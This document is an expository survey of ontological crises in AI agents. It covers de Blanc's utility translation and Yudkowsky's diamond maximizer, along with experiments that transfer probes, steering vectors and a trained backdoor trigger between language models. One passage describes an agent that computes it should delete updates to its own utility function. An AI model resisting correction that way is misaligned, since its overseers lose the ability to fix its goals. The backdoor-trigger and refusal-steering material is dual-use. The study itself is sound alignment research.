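# Can experiments on non-agentic neural networks stand in for ontology shifts in self-improving agents?

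## What is an ontology shift, and what must a stand-in for one reproduce?

In research on artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of states, objects and concepts a system uses to model the world. A chess program's ontology includes pieces and squares, while a weather model's includes pressure, moisture and wind at points on a grid. An ontology shift happens when a system replaces its ontology or revises it deeply. Physics has gone through several such shifts. For example, particles have definite positions in classical mechanics but not in quantum mechanics, so a claim about a particle's position must be restated before anyone can assess it in the newer theory.

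An ontology shift poses an extra difficulty for a system with a goal, because the goal is stated in the old terms. Formal work usually writes a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, higher for states the agent prefers. If an ontology shift removes those states, the function has nothing to score and the goal is no longer well defined. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, which may not contain atoms as basic objects, it isn't obvious what the agent should compute.

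Self-improving agents raise this worry most sharply. These are goal-directed systems that change their own code, weights, instructions or successors to perform better. Because a powerful one could be unavailable or too dangerous to test, some researchers study stand-ins instead, using narrow vision or language networks. Their experiments carry something like a value from one network into another. How much this reveals about agents depends on which parts of the original problem the experiments reproduce.

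### Agents, and networks that are not agents

De Blanc defines an agent as any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a more testable definition: agents are systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, someone who finds that the light switch now opens the garage stops using it for light. A trained image classifier, by contrast, gives the same scan the same label whether the label sends a patient to surgery or is discarded. The classifier is a non-agentic network, meaning a trained network that maps inputs to outputs and does not choose actions over time to reach a goal.

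A system can be highly intelligent without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) names three properties of agents: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. A system can have the first without the last. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a design of this kind, a predictor that estimates how probable statements are and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions. Such a predictor could forecast what a liar will do without lying itself. Ordinary language models are harder to classify because they learn by continuing text written by humans, who have goals, and the 2025 paper warns that models can pick up those goals through imitation. Using a language model in an experiment therefore does not guarantee that the system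 being studied has no goals.

An observer also cannot infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Savage's representation theorem, which *General agents contain world models* (2025) discusses, shows that any agent whose choices meet certain rationality axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility relative to some world model. But it may also be possible to fit a utility function and a world model to a policy that picks actions at random. A utility function can be a part inside the machine or only an observer's summary of what the machine does, and a researcher who wants to watch a utility function move between ontologies needs a machine that contains one.

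### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's proposal covers a simple kind of ontology, the finite state model. The world is always in one of finitely many hidden states. At each time step the agent outputs an action, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading whose probabilities depend on the new state. Each action has a matrix T of transition probabilities, and a single matrix A holds the probabilities of the sensor readings. The old ontology O₀ and the new ontology O₁ have the same actions and sensor readings but may have different numbers of states.

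The utility function U scores the states of O₀. To score the states of O₁, de Blanc looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from new states to old, because only the old states have scores. The map is stochastic: it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The translated goal is the composed utility U∘φ, which gives a new state s the average

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over the old states t.

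Everything now hangs on the choice of φ. De Blanc asks that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels the states, and that it come close to a perfect one-to-one match when the models nearly match. He turns this into a quantity to minimize by adding a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new (it need not be a true inverse), and requiring that each model be able to simulate the other. Start in a state of the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one. Let the old model predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should match what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action. The same must hold in the other direction, with φT₁φ⁻¹ close to T₀. Computer scientists call this two-way simulation bisimulation. The sensor readings must agree as well: A₀φ should be close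 to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in these last two terms that the dimensions of the matrices rule out. His prose gives the workable version.)

"Close" means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum over all outcomes i of P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when the two agree and grows without limit as Q's probability for an outcome that P makes likely approaches zero. If an outcome is certain under P and Q gives it probability 1/2, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. De Blanc chooses the pair φ and φ⁻¹ that minimizes the sum of the divergences over all columns of all the matrices.

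Thomas Colthurst (2013) replied that the agent will seldom need to construct φ, since the evidence for a new theory usually brings a mapping with it. Special relativity, for example, capped velocities at the speed of light and also supplied the rule for combining them. His larger objection is that U∘φ, though it has the right form, is probably not the utility function the agent really wants. De Blanc's own example supports Colthurst more than de Blanc's commentary on it suggests.

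### The corridor

An agent models its world as a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, one that starts from random numbers and makes small improvements until none is left. It settled on several different answers. The best φ from ten runs was this, with each column showing where one new cell goes:

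| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal "right end" assigns a utility of 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the other old cells. Composed with φ, it assigns 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 to the five new cells. The goal carries over exactly, which matches intuition.

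This works because A₀φ reproduces A₁. Adding the rows for old cells 2 and 3, which the sensor cannot tell apart, gives 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0, which matches the new model's row for the reading "neither end" up to rounding. The rows for the two ends match as well. Any goal that depends only on the sensor reading, such as "right end", is therefore preserved. De Blanc wanted to handle goals that depend on more than the sensor reading. He considers defining utility over an agent's percepts, which would sidestep the crisis, but rejects it because builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

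Suppose instead that the goal is to stand in old cell 3. The sensor cannot identify that cell, so the agent has to keep track of its position to find it. Composing this goal with the same φ gives the new cells scores of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Old cell 3 was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. In a corridor of five, the third cell from the left is new cell 3, which scores 0.496, and the cell next to the right end is new cell 4, which scores 1. A programmer who had meant "third from the left" would get an agent that walks to the wrong cell, and the structure of the two corridors is not enough to work out what the programmer meant.

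Graded goals do better. If the old cells score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that further right is always better, the new cells score 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. The scores still rise from left to right but are no longer evenly spaced.

The simulation is rough in the middle cells. An agent in new cell 3 that moves right always arrives in new cell 4, but the prediction made through the old model gives new cell 5 a probability of 0.496, new cell 4 only 0.360, and new cell 3 0.142. De Blanc remarks that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is fair for the end cells, but the round trip from new cell 3 returns to the same cell with a probability of only 0.276, less than for either of its neighbours.

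He calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones, and he leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change. That last gap matters because the shared sensor readings and actions fix the orientation of the corridor. Without them, its mirror image would fit just as well, and the method could map "right end" to "left end".

### Diamonds

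Eliezer Yudkowsky works through a harder case in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The task is to specify an agent that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The agent may have unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems possible to define the amount of it without philosophy, as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

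Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis that their agent can entertain is a universe of classical atoms, in which carbon is a basic kind of object, type 6 say, and the utility function counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. Then the agent meets experimental evidence that atoms consist of nuclei and electrons. Common sense would have it conclude that a carbon atom "really" is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on counting. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and at the time of writing he knew of no formula for it. (De Blanc's φ is a candidate for very small worlds.)

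Without rebinding, the agent cannot represent a universe of nuclei, so the simplest hypothesis that fits its evidence is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the imagined world outside that computer. Its utility function remains defined, but its values no longer correspond to anything its designers would recognize as diamond.

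Fundamental physics makes the story vivid but somewhat misleading. A realistic agent would reason about wings when doing aerodynamics and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model an aeroplane atom by atom, and it would revise those working concepts whenever it found a more economical set. Yudkowsky expects a discovery that changes the agent's most efficient way to represent diamonds to come much earlier than one that changes what it believes diamonds are made of. On that view, ordinary learning could cause an ontology shift without a scientific revolution, which is a large part of the reason for thinking that we might learn something about such shifts from present-day networks.

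A commenter on the entry calls the whole difficulty an artifact of the toy example, since nobody sensible would write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The commenter argues that an agent has to learn its concepts somehow, and that whatever process taught it a concept under the old physics can teach it again under the new. This is a good objection to hand-written goals, but it assumes that the learning process produces the same concept both times. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one model's concept must be recoverable from another's. How often real systems meet those conditions is a separate question.

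In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give another reason not to worry. Everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like people and chairs, so human values can survive a radical change in our model of the underlying physics. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level models change.

### What a stand-in has to reproduce

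The corridor and the diamond maximizer each leave out much of what would happen in a self-improving agent. Five features of the full case matter.

One thing a stand-in must reproduce is a change in representation. The states or concepts in which the system stores information have to change, not just the information itself. Almost any two differently trained networks differ in this way to some degree. A self-improving agent might also replace its sensors and its means of acting, which would remove the common reference points that de Blanc relied on.

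A stand-in also needs something that carries value. In the corridor, this is U, four numbers that anyone can inspect. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the more realistic case in which the agent learns its world model from experience. The agent's designers then have to define utility over a model that does not yet exist, for instance by writing a specification that will pick out the right objects once the agent has learned to represent them. A network that pursues no goal has neither kind of utility function, so the experimenter must choose some internal quantity to use instead.

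The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system in which somebody specified the value and the system that must carry it. The gap is negligible between four cells and five. Demski and Garrabrant consider a successor far more intelligent than the agent that built it, and they compare it to an adult trying to serve a toddler's goals. The toddler's ontology may make no sense to the adult, and the adult could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking the right questions. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor and keeping one's own goals stable while learning, so the gap also opens inside a single agent over time.

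In De Blanc's proposal, programmers would use an outside procedure to translate the utility function into every candidate ontology before they switch the agent on. A self-improving agent may do this translation itself, and it may have a stake in the result. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) distinguishes updates to the utility function that are part of the agent's definition from actions that the agent computes to maximize future utility. The two can conflict, because an agent that maximizes its current, approximate utility function might calculate that it should delete the updates. The approximation would then never improve. Some also hold that rebinding a goal is itself a value judgement.

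Finally, the agent acts on the result. In the example of the programmer who meant "third from the left", the translated goal gives that cell the second-highest score of the five, which is reasonably accurate as a measurement. But an agent that maximizes the score goes to new cell 4 and stays there, achieving nothing by the intended standard. As Demski and Garrabrant explain in discussing Goodhart's law, optimization amplifies small differences between a stated goal and the real one. In a network that only outputs scores, the same error would remain small.

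### Why use networks without goals?

Such networks leave out a great deal, so their appeal is mostly practical. They are comparatively safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, and that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic. They also take little enough compute that a researcher can train them many times and tell a real effect from an accident of one training run. Researchers also have complete access to their insides. Chris Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that a researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, read all the connection weights, switch neurons off, and share the identical "brain" with another laboratory. Neuroscientists already use artificial networks as stand-ins for living brains for the same reasons,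 and *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes in-silico experiments that go beyond what living tissue allows. If governments prohibited general agents, narrow networks might be the only systems left to test.

In AI safety, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also recommends using simplified AI systems as "model organisms", and compares them to the mice in which medical researchers induce a disease before they try a treatment on people. One of its examples is a model in which researchers plant the fault they want to study, a backdoor that makes the model behave harmfully only when a particular trigger appears. A network without goals differs from such a model because it lacks the part in which the fault would occur.

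A stand-in's usefulness depends on external validity, the degree to which a result found in one system holds in the system one cares about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the usual definition from social science, which is whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to machine learning, where it concerns how much a treatment's effect differs between training recipes. The paper examines experiments in which a small model takes the place of a large one. Because researchers can control and repeat such experiments, the effects they find are usually real, but the record on whether those effects hold at full scale is mixed. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67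 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Other predictions failed once the mix of training data changed. Behaviour that emerges only above a certain size cannot be studied in models below that size.

König and colleagues add that no number of small-scale experiments can establish that a result will hold at large scale, so further experiments at the larger scale are needed. With self-improving agents, those may be the same experiments that the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary. Their small models are scaled-down versions of the target, built to the same recipe, whereas a vision network is not a small self-improving agent. Using a vision network therefore also raises the problem they call construct validity, which is whether an experiment manipulates and measures what the research question is about. To be valid in this sense, these experiments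 must move a quantity between two networks that is a value in the same sense as de Blanc's U.

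## How do experiments carry a value from one network to another?

Experimenters mostly use simple quantities to stand in for U, the utility function, such as the label a classifier gives an image, a score for how strongly a concept is present in a text, or a direction inside a language model that makes a behaviour more or less likely. The closest stand-in would be the output of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers according to what people prefer.

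These experiments all depend on activations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers produce when it processes an input. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two networks given the same sentence produce different lists, often of different lengths, and the seventh number in one list may be unrelated to the seventh in the other. To carry a value across, the experimenter needs a map between the two spaces. The experimenter fits this map without changing either network's weights.

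### Probes, directions and linear maps

To find a concept inside a network, a researcher can run the network on inputs that show the concept and on inputs that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the network runs, which often changes the output in the expected way. A probe detects a concept without changing the activations. It is a small linear classifier that computes the score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples.

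The experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs, records their activations, and fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) that predicts one network's activations from the other's with as little squared error as possible. The experimenter then uses this map to transfer the direction or the probe from one network to the other.

Experimenters map a steering vector forwards, from the old network to the new one. To use an old probe on the new network, they map the new network's activations back into the old network's space and score them with the probe. This is de Blanc's U∘φ, with the probe in place of U and the fitted map in place of φ.

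### A worked example with tomatoes

Suppose an old network represents a tomato by two numbers, its ripeness and its size. A new network also uses two numbers, but they are colour plus size, and size, where colour runs from 0 for green to 1 for red. The experimenter doesn't know this and sees only the activations for four tomatoes:

| Tomato | Old network | New network | Transferred ripeness score |
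|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unripe, green | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Small, ripe, red | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Large, unripe, green | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Large, ripe, red | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 |

The value is ripeness, and the old probe, w = (1, 0), reads off the first number. Copying this probe into the new network without a map would give scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so a large green tomato would score the same as a small red one. The map that sends a new activation (x, y) to (x − y, y) reproduces the old activations exactly. Three tomatoes are enough to fix an affine map in two dimensions, and the map also fits the fourth, though this is only a small test. Composing the old probe with the map gives the score x − y, which is right for all four tomatoes and for a half-ripe tomato of medium size, which is (0.5, 1.5) in the old network and (2, 1.5) in the new.

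Steering needs the map in the other direction, which sends (r, s) to (r + s, s). Raising ripeness by one means adding (1, 0) in the old network, which the map sends to (1, 0) in the new one. This differs from the vector for reading ripeness in the new network, which is (1, −1). An experimenter who used the steering vector as a probe would again rate large green tomatoes too highly.

Some tomato varieties stay green when ripe. The old network represents a small, ripe tomato of this kind as (1, 1) and gives it a ripeness of 1. The new network also represents it as (1, 1), because its colour is 0 and its size is 1, but the transferred score is 0. The map had no error on any of the tomatoes used to fit or test it. A better fit wouldn't help, since the new network gives this tomato and an unripe one identical activations. Colour and ripeness always matched in the shared inputs, so the fit could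 not reveal that the new network represented colour and not ripeness. The transferred score would also be wrong for a red plastic ball of the same size, which would get a 1.

### Transfer between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried probes and steering vectors between models of the same family. They fitted two maps together, one from the smaller model to the larger and one back, and penalized round trips that did not return to their starting point. The pair therefore works much like de Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹. For probes, they used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and eight datasets in which each text has one of two labels. When a probe trained on the smaller model scored activations mapped down from the larger one, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on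 the larger model.

Transfer was less consistent for steering. The vectors were meant to make Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters answer in a language other than English, and the team counted how many responses to 163 prompts were in the right language. Transfer worked on average. For some languages, the transferred vector did about as well as one computed in the receiving model itself, but for others it did almost nothing. It tended to work better for common languages.

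Chen and colleagues also looked at which features transfer between two GPT-2 models. Features of sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features of meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Any goal worth preserving will depend on features of meaning, so their uneven transfer matters most here, and it isn't very reassuring.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved behaviours that sound more like values from the smaller Gemma-2 model to the larger. They fitted the map to ten million tokens of general text, with chat data mixed in for chat models. One vector changed how often a model refused harmful requests, and it had about the same effect as a vector computed in the larger model. Others changed the answers to multiple-choice questions about whether the model would make a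 given statement, one of which is about pursuing its goals in secret. The team measured how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other, and on most tasks transferred and native steering shifted this preference in closely similar ways. That is about as near to a goal as these experiments get, but it is still a choice between two printed answers. (One detail looks like a slip. Bello and colleagues add the map's constant shift to the steering vector. Chen and colleagues leave it out, which is better, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations and the shift cancels.)

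In a post on the forum LessWrong, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe training pairs of Llama models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion) to produce a hostile sentence when the prompt contained one tag and to behave normally when it contained another. They then mapped the small model's activations for the harmless tag into the large model and used them to replace its activations for the harmful tag. They report that the mapped activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the large model's own activations for the harmless tag did.

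To check that the map preserved more than this one switch, they fed mapped activations into the large model and had a language model rate how closely the resulting text matched the original, on a scale up to 5. Mapped activations scored 3.75 on harmless prompts and 4.34 on prompts with the trigger. Replacing the layer's activations with their average scored 1.50 and 1.00, respectively. An affine map did roughly as well as a nonlinear one for Llama but much worse for Qwen. Running the Llama map backwards failed on most prompts.

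The 96% is weaker evidence about value transfer than it seems, because Oozeer and colleagues had trained the same fault into both models and fitted the map on the data that contained it. The large model already had both behaviours, and the mapped activations selected one of them. After an ontology shift, nobody can assume that the new model of the world already contains the old goal and needs only a signal to activate it.

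Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fitted their map on harmless inputs only. They studied unsafe tool calls, in which a language model asks outside software to do something harmful, such as screening out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they computed a direction by averaging activations, with a positive weight for prompts that led to unsafe calls more often than usual and a negative weight for the rest. They then mapped the direction into the 70-billion version and subtracted it there. Across 800 responses to 40 new scenarios, in five languages, the rate of unsafe calls fell by 35 percentage points. The same procedure lowered the rate by about 8 points in a pair of Ministral models. Ordinary tool use was barely affected.

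The controls make this harder to interpret. Random directions of the same strength moved the rates by at most 1.6 points. But when the team steered the 70-billion-parameter model the opposite way, a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one (46.5 points against 27.5). Shuffled labels contain no information about which prompts are unsafe, but they still produce a direction along which the model's activations naturally vary, which a random direction mostly isn't. Part of the effect may therefore come from pushing hard along any direction of that kind. The 35-point fall also depends on which language model is the judge, ranging from 12 to 39 points across different judges.

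A reward score should be transferable between networks in the same way, because a reward model is typically a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs the reward, and such a layer is a probe. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses this design with a Gemma model, but tests transfer between languages within a single network. The researchers train the reward model on preferences about English text and test it on Korean, Thai and Chinese. Experiments that move a reward score between two frozen networks are hard to find, though they would be the closest match to de Blanc's problem.

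### Stitching, and why good performance can mislead

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, by training a small linear layer called the stitch between them. For an input x, the combined network computes receiver_late(stitch(sender_early(x))). The value is whatever the receiver's output stands for, which in vision is usually a class label. Chen and colleagues stitched the early layers of GPT-2 small to the late layers of GPT-2 medium. The combination predicted text almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small does alone, so the larger receiver could not make up for what its sender lacked.

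Researchers have often taken successful stitching as evidence that two networks hold similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (ICML 2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu built cases where this inference fails. They trained one image classifier on patches of plain colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network and trained the stitch on colour patches labelled as digits, for example red as "0" and green as "1". Although these images contained no digits, the combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer where they tried the stitch. The digit network on its own scores 99% on digits.

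Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with clusters of random vectors, one cluster for each class, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. From the fourth block of layers onwards, the receiver classified the random vectors with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% on its own photographs. They think this is simply because the vectors form tidy clusters. A stitch trained on labels needs only to send each cluster to some region where the receiver gives the desired answer, whatever the cluster originally meant. Accuracy dropped when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap.

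The most telling experiment on value transfer uses a single network as both sender and receiver, so leaving the activations alone would be a perfect translation. But Smith and colleagues trained the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 should come out as 8, and in the later layers it matched the original network's accuracy. If the label is the value, the stitch carried across the wrong value with no loss in measured performance. A successful stitch therefore can't establish shared meaning, although some stitches do fail. A network trained on images with misleading textures, for instance, could not match the ImageNet network's accuracy when stitched into it.

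*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialized network to check how much the stitch can learn without a trained sender. It also bounds the error after stitching in terms of a similarity score between the two representations.

Maps fitted directly to activations, like those in the language-model experiments, are harder to fool in this way, because sending the activations for a 7 to those for an 8 would produce a large error during fitting. But they can still have the tomato problem, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a direct reply to the ICML paper. They trained a classifier on photographs with one added pixel whose colour identified the class. It relied so heavily on the pixel that it did little better than chance on ordinary photographs.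 When they stitched it into a normal classifier and used photographs with the pixel, the two still agreed closely in the deep layers. This happened whether they trained the stitch on labels, on the receiver's outputs or on its activations.

As a remedy, they start from random noise and adjust an image until the sender's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. They train the stitch on such images, using the receiver's own responses to them as targets, and test it on ordinary images. If the two networks depend on the same cues, the receiver should respond to the adjusted image much as it does to the photograph, and the stitch will work. For the pixel-reading sender, agreement soon fell to chance. Agreement fell less for two networks that differed only in their random starting point.

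The same test would have caught the error with the tomatoes. The new network gives a ripe green tomato and an unripe one the same activations, but the old network scores them 1 and 0, so no map can fit both. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they point out that no independent standard of similarity exists to check their method against. None of the language-model experiments includes a test like this. It would be harder to run on text, because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel can.

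### Swapping activity in both directions

Stitching carries activity in only one direction and replaces all of the receiving network's activity at the stitched layer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) sets a stricter test, in which two networks should be able to exchange the part of their activity that matters for some behaviour while each keeps the rest.

Most of the experiments use small networks that count. A network receives a series of object symbols, then a trigger symbol, and must produce one response symbol for each object. Suppose network 1 has received five objects and network 2 has received three. If the experimenter moves the count from network 2 into network 1, network 1 should then produce three responses. The count is the "value" here, meaning a quantity that controls what the network does next.

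To find where each network keeps the count, the method learns a rotation of each activation space, Q₁ and Q₂, that gathers the relevant information into the first few coordinates. For networks of equal size, the activation after the swap is

h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂].

D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − D does the opposite. The bracket combines the count from network 2 with everything else from network 1, and Q₁⁻¹ converts the result back into a form network 1 can use. Training adjusts the rotations until the networks behave correctly after swaps in both directions and after swaps between two inputs within the same network. The reported score is the one for the worst direction. Testing swaps in both directions resembles de Blanc's requirement that each model be able to simulate the other.

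The method is stricter than stitching. Between recurrent networks trained on the same counting task, swaps needed about four coordinates to work, while a stitch of rank two was nearly perfect. Grant explains that a stitch can use activity that has no effect on the sending network's own behaviour, and that it needs only one workable activation for each answer.

Other networks learned to respond with the number of objects modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. The experimenter could find and manipulate a number inside each network, but swapping it between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than that would suggest. Two networks can both represent "how many" but do so differently because they use it for different purposes. Findings about classifiers may therefore not apply to agents, which use their concepts to choose actions.

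Grant also tried the method on language models with 1.5 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others to be non-toxic. Toxic models exchanged activity more successfully with each other than with non-toxic ones. Non-toxic models showed no such advantage when paired with each other, so the result is only a hint that the method can detect a difference in something value-like.

### Translation without shared inputs

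The experiments described so far link the two networks through either inputs that both have processed or the correct answers. Jha, Zhang and colleagues used neither in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings, which are vectors that summarize passages of text, from one model to another. They trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages.

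An adapter for each model sends its embeddings into a common space, and a second adapter sends them out again into either model's space. The training combines several requirements:

- A separate network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to defeat it.
- An embedding that goes into the common space and back out to its own model should come back unchanged.
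- So should an embedding translated into the other model's space and back.
- Passages that were close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

For one pair of models, dropping either the round trip between models or the rule about distances cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

The value in this case is a class label. To read it off, the experimenter embeds the name of each possible label with the new model and picks the label closest to the translated text. Before that can work, the translation has to land near the right point. For translation from a model called GTR to one called E5, the results were as follows:

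| Texts | Average cosine similarity to the true embedding | True embedding is the nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia answers, as in training | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, with 1 for a perfect match. It barely changes between the rows, while the share of correct matches falls sharply. A simpler matching method also reached 0.83 on the Wikipedia texts but got none of the matches right, so cosine similarity is a nearly useless measure of success. Label accuracy falls along with match accuracy. On tweets, the top label was right 30% of the time, compared with 31% with E5's own embeddings. On medical records, the ten nearest disease labels included a correct one for only 9% of translated records, which is no better than with untranslated GTR embeddings. With E5's own embeddings,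 the figure was 97%.

This is one of the worst pairs. Others kept half or more of their matches on medical records, and two closely related models kept all of them. Jha and colleagues take their results as support for a strong version of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks are converging on one shared representation. For value transfer, vec2vec matters because it comes close to what de Blanc asked for, a translation based on structure alone. In his corridor example, sensor readings were needed to tell left from right. Text embeddings are apparently irregular enough that their orientation can be recovered from their shape, at least for the kind of text used in training.

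### Who does the translating?

These experiments reproduce the change in representation, but only as a difference between two finished networks. The networks usually come from the same family and take the same input format, so many of the reference points that de Blanc relied on are still there. The capability gap is also modest. The largest step, from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, is about ninefold.

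These experiments almost completely leave out an agent that handles its own translation. Bonás and colleagues tried different steering strengths on the receiving model and kept one that worked without damaging ordinary tool use. Oozeer and colleagues chose which layers to connect by testing where steering worked in each model. Jha and colleagues trained several translators and kept the best. In each case, a person who already knew what a successful transfer looked like made the choice. Such human selection is a fair stand-in for de Blanc's outside procedure, but a poor one for an agent that has to decide for itself what its old goal now refers to.

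These experiments also didn't include a search for the inputs with the highest transferred score. An agent that chose tomatoes by such a score would reject ripe green ones and might well choose red plastic balls.

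## When is a concept guaranteed to translate between two models of the world?

Researchers in the experiments above learned whether a translation existed by fitting one and testing it. Wentworth and Lorell ask when someone could know beforehand. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have quite different internal parts, a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Identical predictions therefore don't guarantee that a concept in one model has a counterpart in the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that concepts of a certain kind always have a counterpart if the two models meet certain conditions, regardless of how the models are implemented. This result is the strongest formal support for the view that translation doesn't depend on architecture.

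The theorem is about latent variables, which are quantities we infer rather than observe directly, such as the bias of a coin, which we infer from its flips. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same piece of the world. They observe it in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and their models agree on the probability of each combination of observations. Each of them explains the observations with one latent variable, and Bob's may look nothing like Alice's. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers.

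### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between two parts of the world if the parts are independent once you know its value. For example, temperature mediates between two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. If you don't know the temperature, fast molecules in one chunk are evidence of fast molecules in the other, because they suggest the gas is hot. Once you know the temperature, learning the details of one chunk gives you no further information about the other.

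A latent is redundant if you can read its value from each part alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. If you cut the bicycle into small patches, you can tell the colour from any one of them. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, though, because they also share things like the lighting.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas is a natural latent, at least approximately, since a good measurement of any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature of the rest.

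### Why the translation has to exist

The central result is that a latent mediating between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them. The proof is short when there are two parts and no errors.

Let Alice's latent be the colour of the bicycle, which every patch shows. We know only that Bob's latent mediates, meaning that the patches are independent given its value. Suppose that for some value of Bob's latent, the bicycle could be red or blue with equal probability. Each patch would then be red half the time, and because the patches are independent given that value, the left patch would be red and the right one blue a quarter of the time. This can't happen, since both patches always show the same colour. Any other split between red and blue leads to the same contradiction unless one of them has a probability of zero. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly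 one colour, and a table of those colours is the translation Alice wanted.

The same argument works in general. If Λ′ is redundant, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given a value of the mediator Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A quantity that is independent of itself can't vary, so Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

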